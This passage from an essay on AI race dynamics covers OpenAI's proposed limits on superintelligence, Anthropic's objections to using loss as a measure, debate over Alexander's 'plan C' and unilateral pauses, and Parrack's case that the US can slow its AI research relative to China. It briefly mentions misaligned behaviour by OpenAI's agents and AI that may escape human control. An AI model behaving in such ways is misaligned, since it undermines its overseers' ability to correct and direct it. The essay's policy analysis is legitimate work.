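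OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November. They proposed that labs agree on limits to how much smarter than people AI can get, and put safeguards in place before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improved. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their argument that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond human understanding. On this view, a company like Alder could have an AI aligned with its shareholders' goals and still be unable to direct it.

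Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures for pretraining loss, the logarithm of perplexity, and offered to work on shared measures. But he argued that loss is a poor basis for a limit. Developers measure it before reinforcement learning, the later training that teaches models to write code or solve scientific problems, so it misses much of what makes models capable. He added that labs could game the measure, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

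Kaplan's last objection resembles what happens in Gan's model when labs must spend more on safety but remain free to race. Computing power alone would be a worse measure in one respect, because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using it more efficiently, as a member of METR pointed out (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

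Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests publishing how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Several measures together would be harder to game than one. But Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI's figures show competitors where the company stands, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, that kind of information makes a race more dangerous unless the teams also agree to limits.

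### Using a lead or stopping

If limits fail, a developer that takes safety seriously has to decide whether to keep developing AI. In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, defended continuing under some conditions. SURA, short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", is the view that people at a reckless AI company should stop work and warn the public. Alexander still prefers a pause to a race. In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), he ranks a mutual pause that includes governments first and a pause among the most safety-minded companies second.

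Alexander also wants to keep open an option he calls plan C. The safety-minded companies would build the most powerful AI first, with as long a lead as possible. They would then stop improving its capabilities, work on making it safe, and release it just before less careful rivals caught up.

The case for plan C depends on the value of a lead. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that companies can take on monitoring and delays only if they have a lead and some market power. He adds that if the leaders paused now, the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. (The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.) In the 2016 model, too, the winner's safety level rises with its lead.

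Gan's assumptions give a rough idea of how much a lab could reduce danger by using its lead for safety work. If the lab moved all its capability research into safety, each month of work would lower the danger of everything it did afterwards by about 17 per cent, and six months would lower it by about two thirds. These figures leave out the danger of having the powerful model around in the meantime. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have a lead of less than a month, which would make plan C much less valuable.

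In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) also objects to the plan on moral grounds, arguing that it amounts to the same thing as openly nationalistic plans to win the race. In both, people decide that powerful AI is dangerous and that they are the good side, so they hurry to build it first. Buterin cites Alexander's earlier distinction between logical debate, which works better for people who are right, and violence, which works equally well for anyone. Racing is like violence in this respect, because any group that trusts itself can use the same argument. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) discusses three cases in which an actor justified acceleration by claiming to be better at safety.

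Alexander replies that he favours bargaining and accepts that the careful companies might fail to agree on a pause. His position is easier to defend as a last resort than as a policy from the start. A company preparing for plan C has to race now, which gives its rivals a reason to race and makes his preferred pause less likely. Buterin's rule of acting as one would want everyone to act avoids this problem, but it gives a careful company less guidance once its rivals have refused to stop.

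Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thinks anyone building something that might kill everyone needs an extremely good reason to continue. He also thinks people who leave and raise the alarm do get results. He adds that the practical differences are smaller than they look, because Alexander also supports a global pause.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes a compromise in which one company stops its capability research and resumes if others don't follow. Its staff would work on alignment and products in the meantime. In Gan's race model, a lab that arrives three months after two equally fast rivals still has about a 29 per cent chance of winning, compared with 33 per cent if all three arrive together. A company might reasonably accept that reduction to find out whether the others will stop. Irving thinks it could even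 be easier to get one company to pause than to get several to promise a conditional pause, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about one another.

A global pause would avoid many of these problems, because nobody would gain a lead and researchers would have more time to solve alignment before the next generation of AI. The main objection is that the pause might not hold. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a treaty would be extremely unstable because a few months' lead could decide which country dominates the other.

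Countries will be more tempted to break an AI treaty if they think AI is less dangerous. Suppose two countries would share the future equally under a treaty. A country that secretly broke it would be risking its half for a chance at the whole, which makes sense only if it thinks it has more than a 50 per cent chance of keeping control of its AI. Better evidence of danger would therefore make the treaty more stable, while a convincing but mistaken claim to have solved alignment would make it less stable. Each side would also need a way to detect cheating.

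The number of parties could also make an agreement difficult. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, some of whose leaders dismissed safety concerns. Few of these programmes could have trained a leading model, so an agreement might start with a handful of companies and the governments of the United States and China. The same paper warns that a race would make it harder for those two countries to cooperate on safety research.

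### Whether the United States can afford to slow down

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, argues that the United States has enough of an advantage over China to pace its AI research. Parrack uses "pacing" to mean deliberately running research below full speed, for example by limiting the computing power it uses, while people continue to use AI. Fear of China is a common reason for rejecting a slower pace. American labs are only a few months ahead of Chinese labs in research, but the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI.

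Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart, which would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their AI systems were equally capable. This suggests that research speed grows roughly with the square root of computing power. The American lab could therefore match its counterpart's research speed with less than a third of its computing power and use the rest for safety, security and customers.

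The United States would also have far more AI at work. If China has one unit of computing power and the United States has nine, and each uses half a unit for research, China has half a unit left to run AI and the United States has 8.5, or 17 times as much. Parrack thinks this would be enough to provide several AI defenders for every Chinese attacker. But those defenders are useful only if they are aligned, which is a reason to use some of the advantage for safety.

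Pacing may also delay developers less than it seems to. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and it notified more than 100 organisations about misaligned behaviour by its agents. More careful work might have avoided some of these delays. A slower pace would also give American labs time to protect their models from theft, which could quickly erase their lead.

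Parrack considers three ways the argument could fail:

- **China pools its computing power and the United States can't.** If five American labs had equal shares of the nine units, each would have 1.8. If China put its whole unit into one research project, any American lab that used less than 56 per cent of its computing power for research would fall behind. The American labs could cooperate, but competition law might make that difficult.
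- **Export controls fail.** The advantage depends on China continuing to have trouble getting advanced chips. If China's computing power doubled every six months and America's every year, the two would be level after a little over three years.
- **The United States loses its lead by accident.** More capable AI speeds up research, tenfold over the whole takeoff in Gan's models. Nine times as much computing power makes research only about three times as fast, so a large enough Chinese lead in capability could outweigh it.

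Export controls seem to be the most important of these, because a large enough advantage in computing power would make it possible to correct the other two. The argument concerns only a race between countries. American labs would still race one another unless a common rule applied to all of them.

### When the controls are dangerous too

A rule about computing power is relatively easy to enforce, because large data centres are hard to hide and monitoring chips can reveal large training runs. But such a rule affects only how fast AI advances. It doesn't prevent anyone from eventually building an AI with the locust-like values that Carlsmith fears would win an unrestricted competition.

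To stop that, an authority would need people or AI systems that could examine the goals of every powerful AI, including Alder's, and the power to shut down any system that failed. As training became more efficient, the authority would also have to monitor smaller and smaller computers. If the computing power needed for a dangerous AI halved every year, after ten years it would have to monitor machines about a thousandth as powerful as the ones it started with.

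Reducing the number of developers would make monitoring easier, and the race models suggest that it would also make development safer, since a single developer would have no rival to beat. But having only one developer would remove the protection that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein see in a multipolar world, where people may survive even if many AI systems don't share their values. Whoever controlled that developer, or the authority that examined everyone else's AI, could use that position against people whose values were merely unpopular.

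Carlsmith thinks good futures probably require some restrictions of this kind, even though they frighten him. Limits on speed and computing power are less risky than limits on values, because an inspector can check them without deciding which goals are acceptable. They could also give people time to design stronger controls that no single government or company could take over. Stronger controls are worth having only if they are less dangerous than the rivals they prevent. The commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought that doing nothing about locust-like rivals would lose 20 per cent of the future's expected value. By that estimate, even perfectly effective controls would do more harm than good if they had more than a one in five chance of producing a permanent tyranny in which nothing of value survived.
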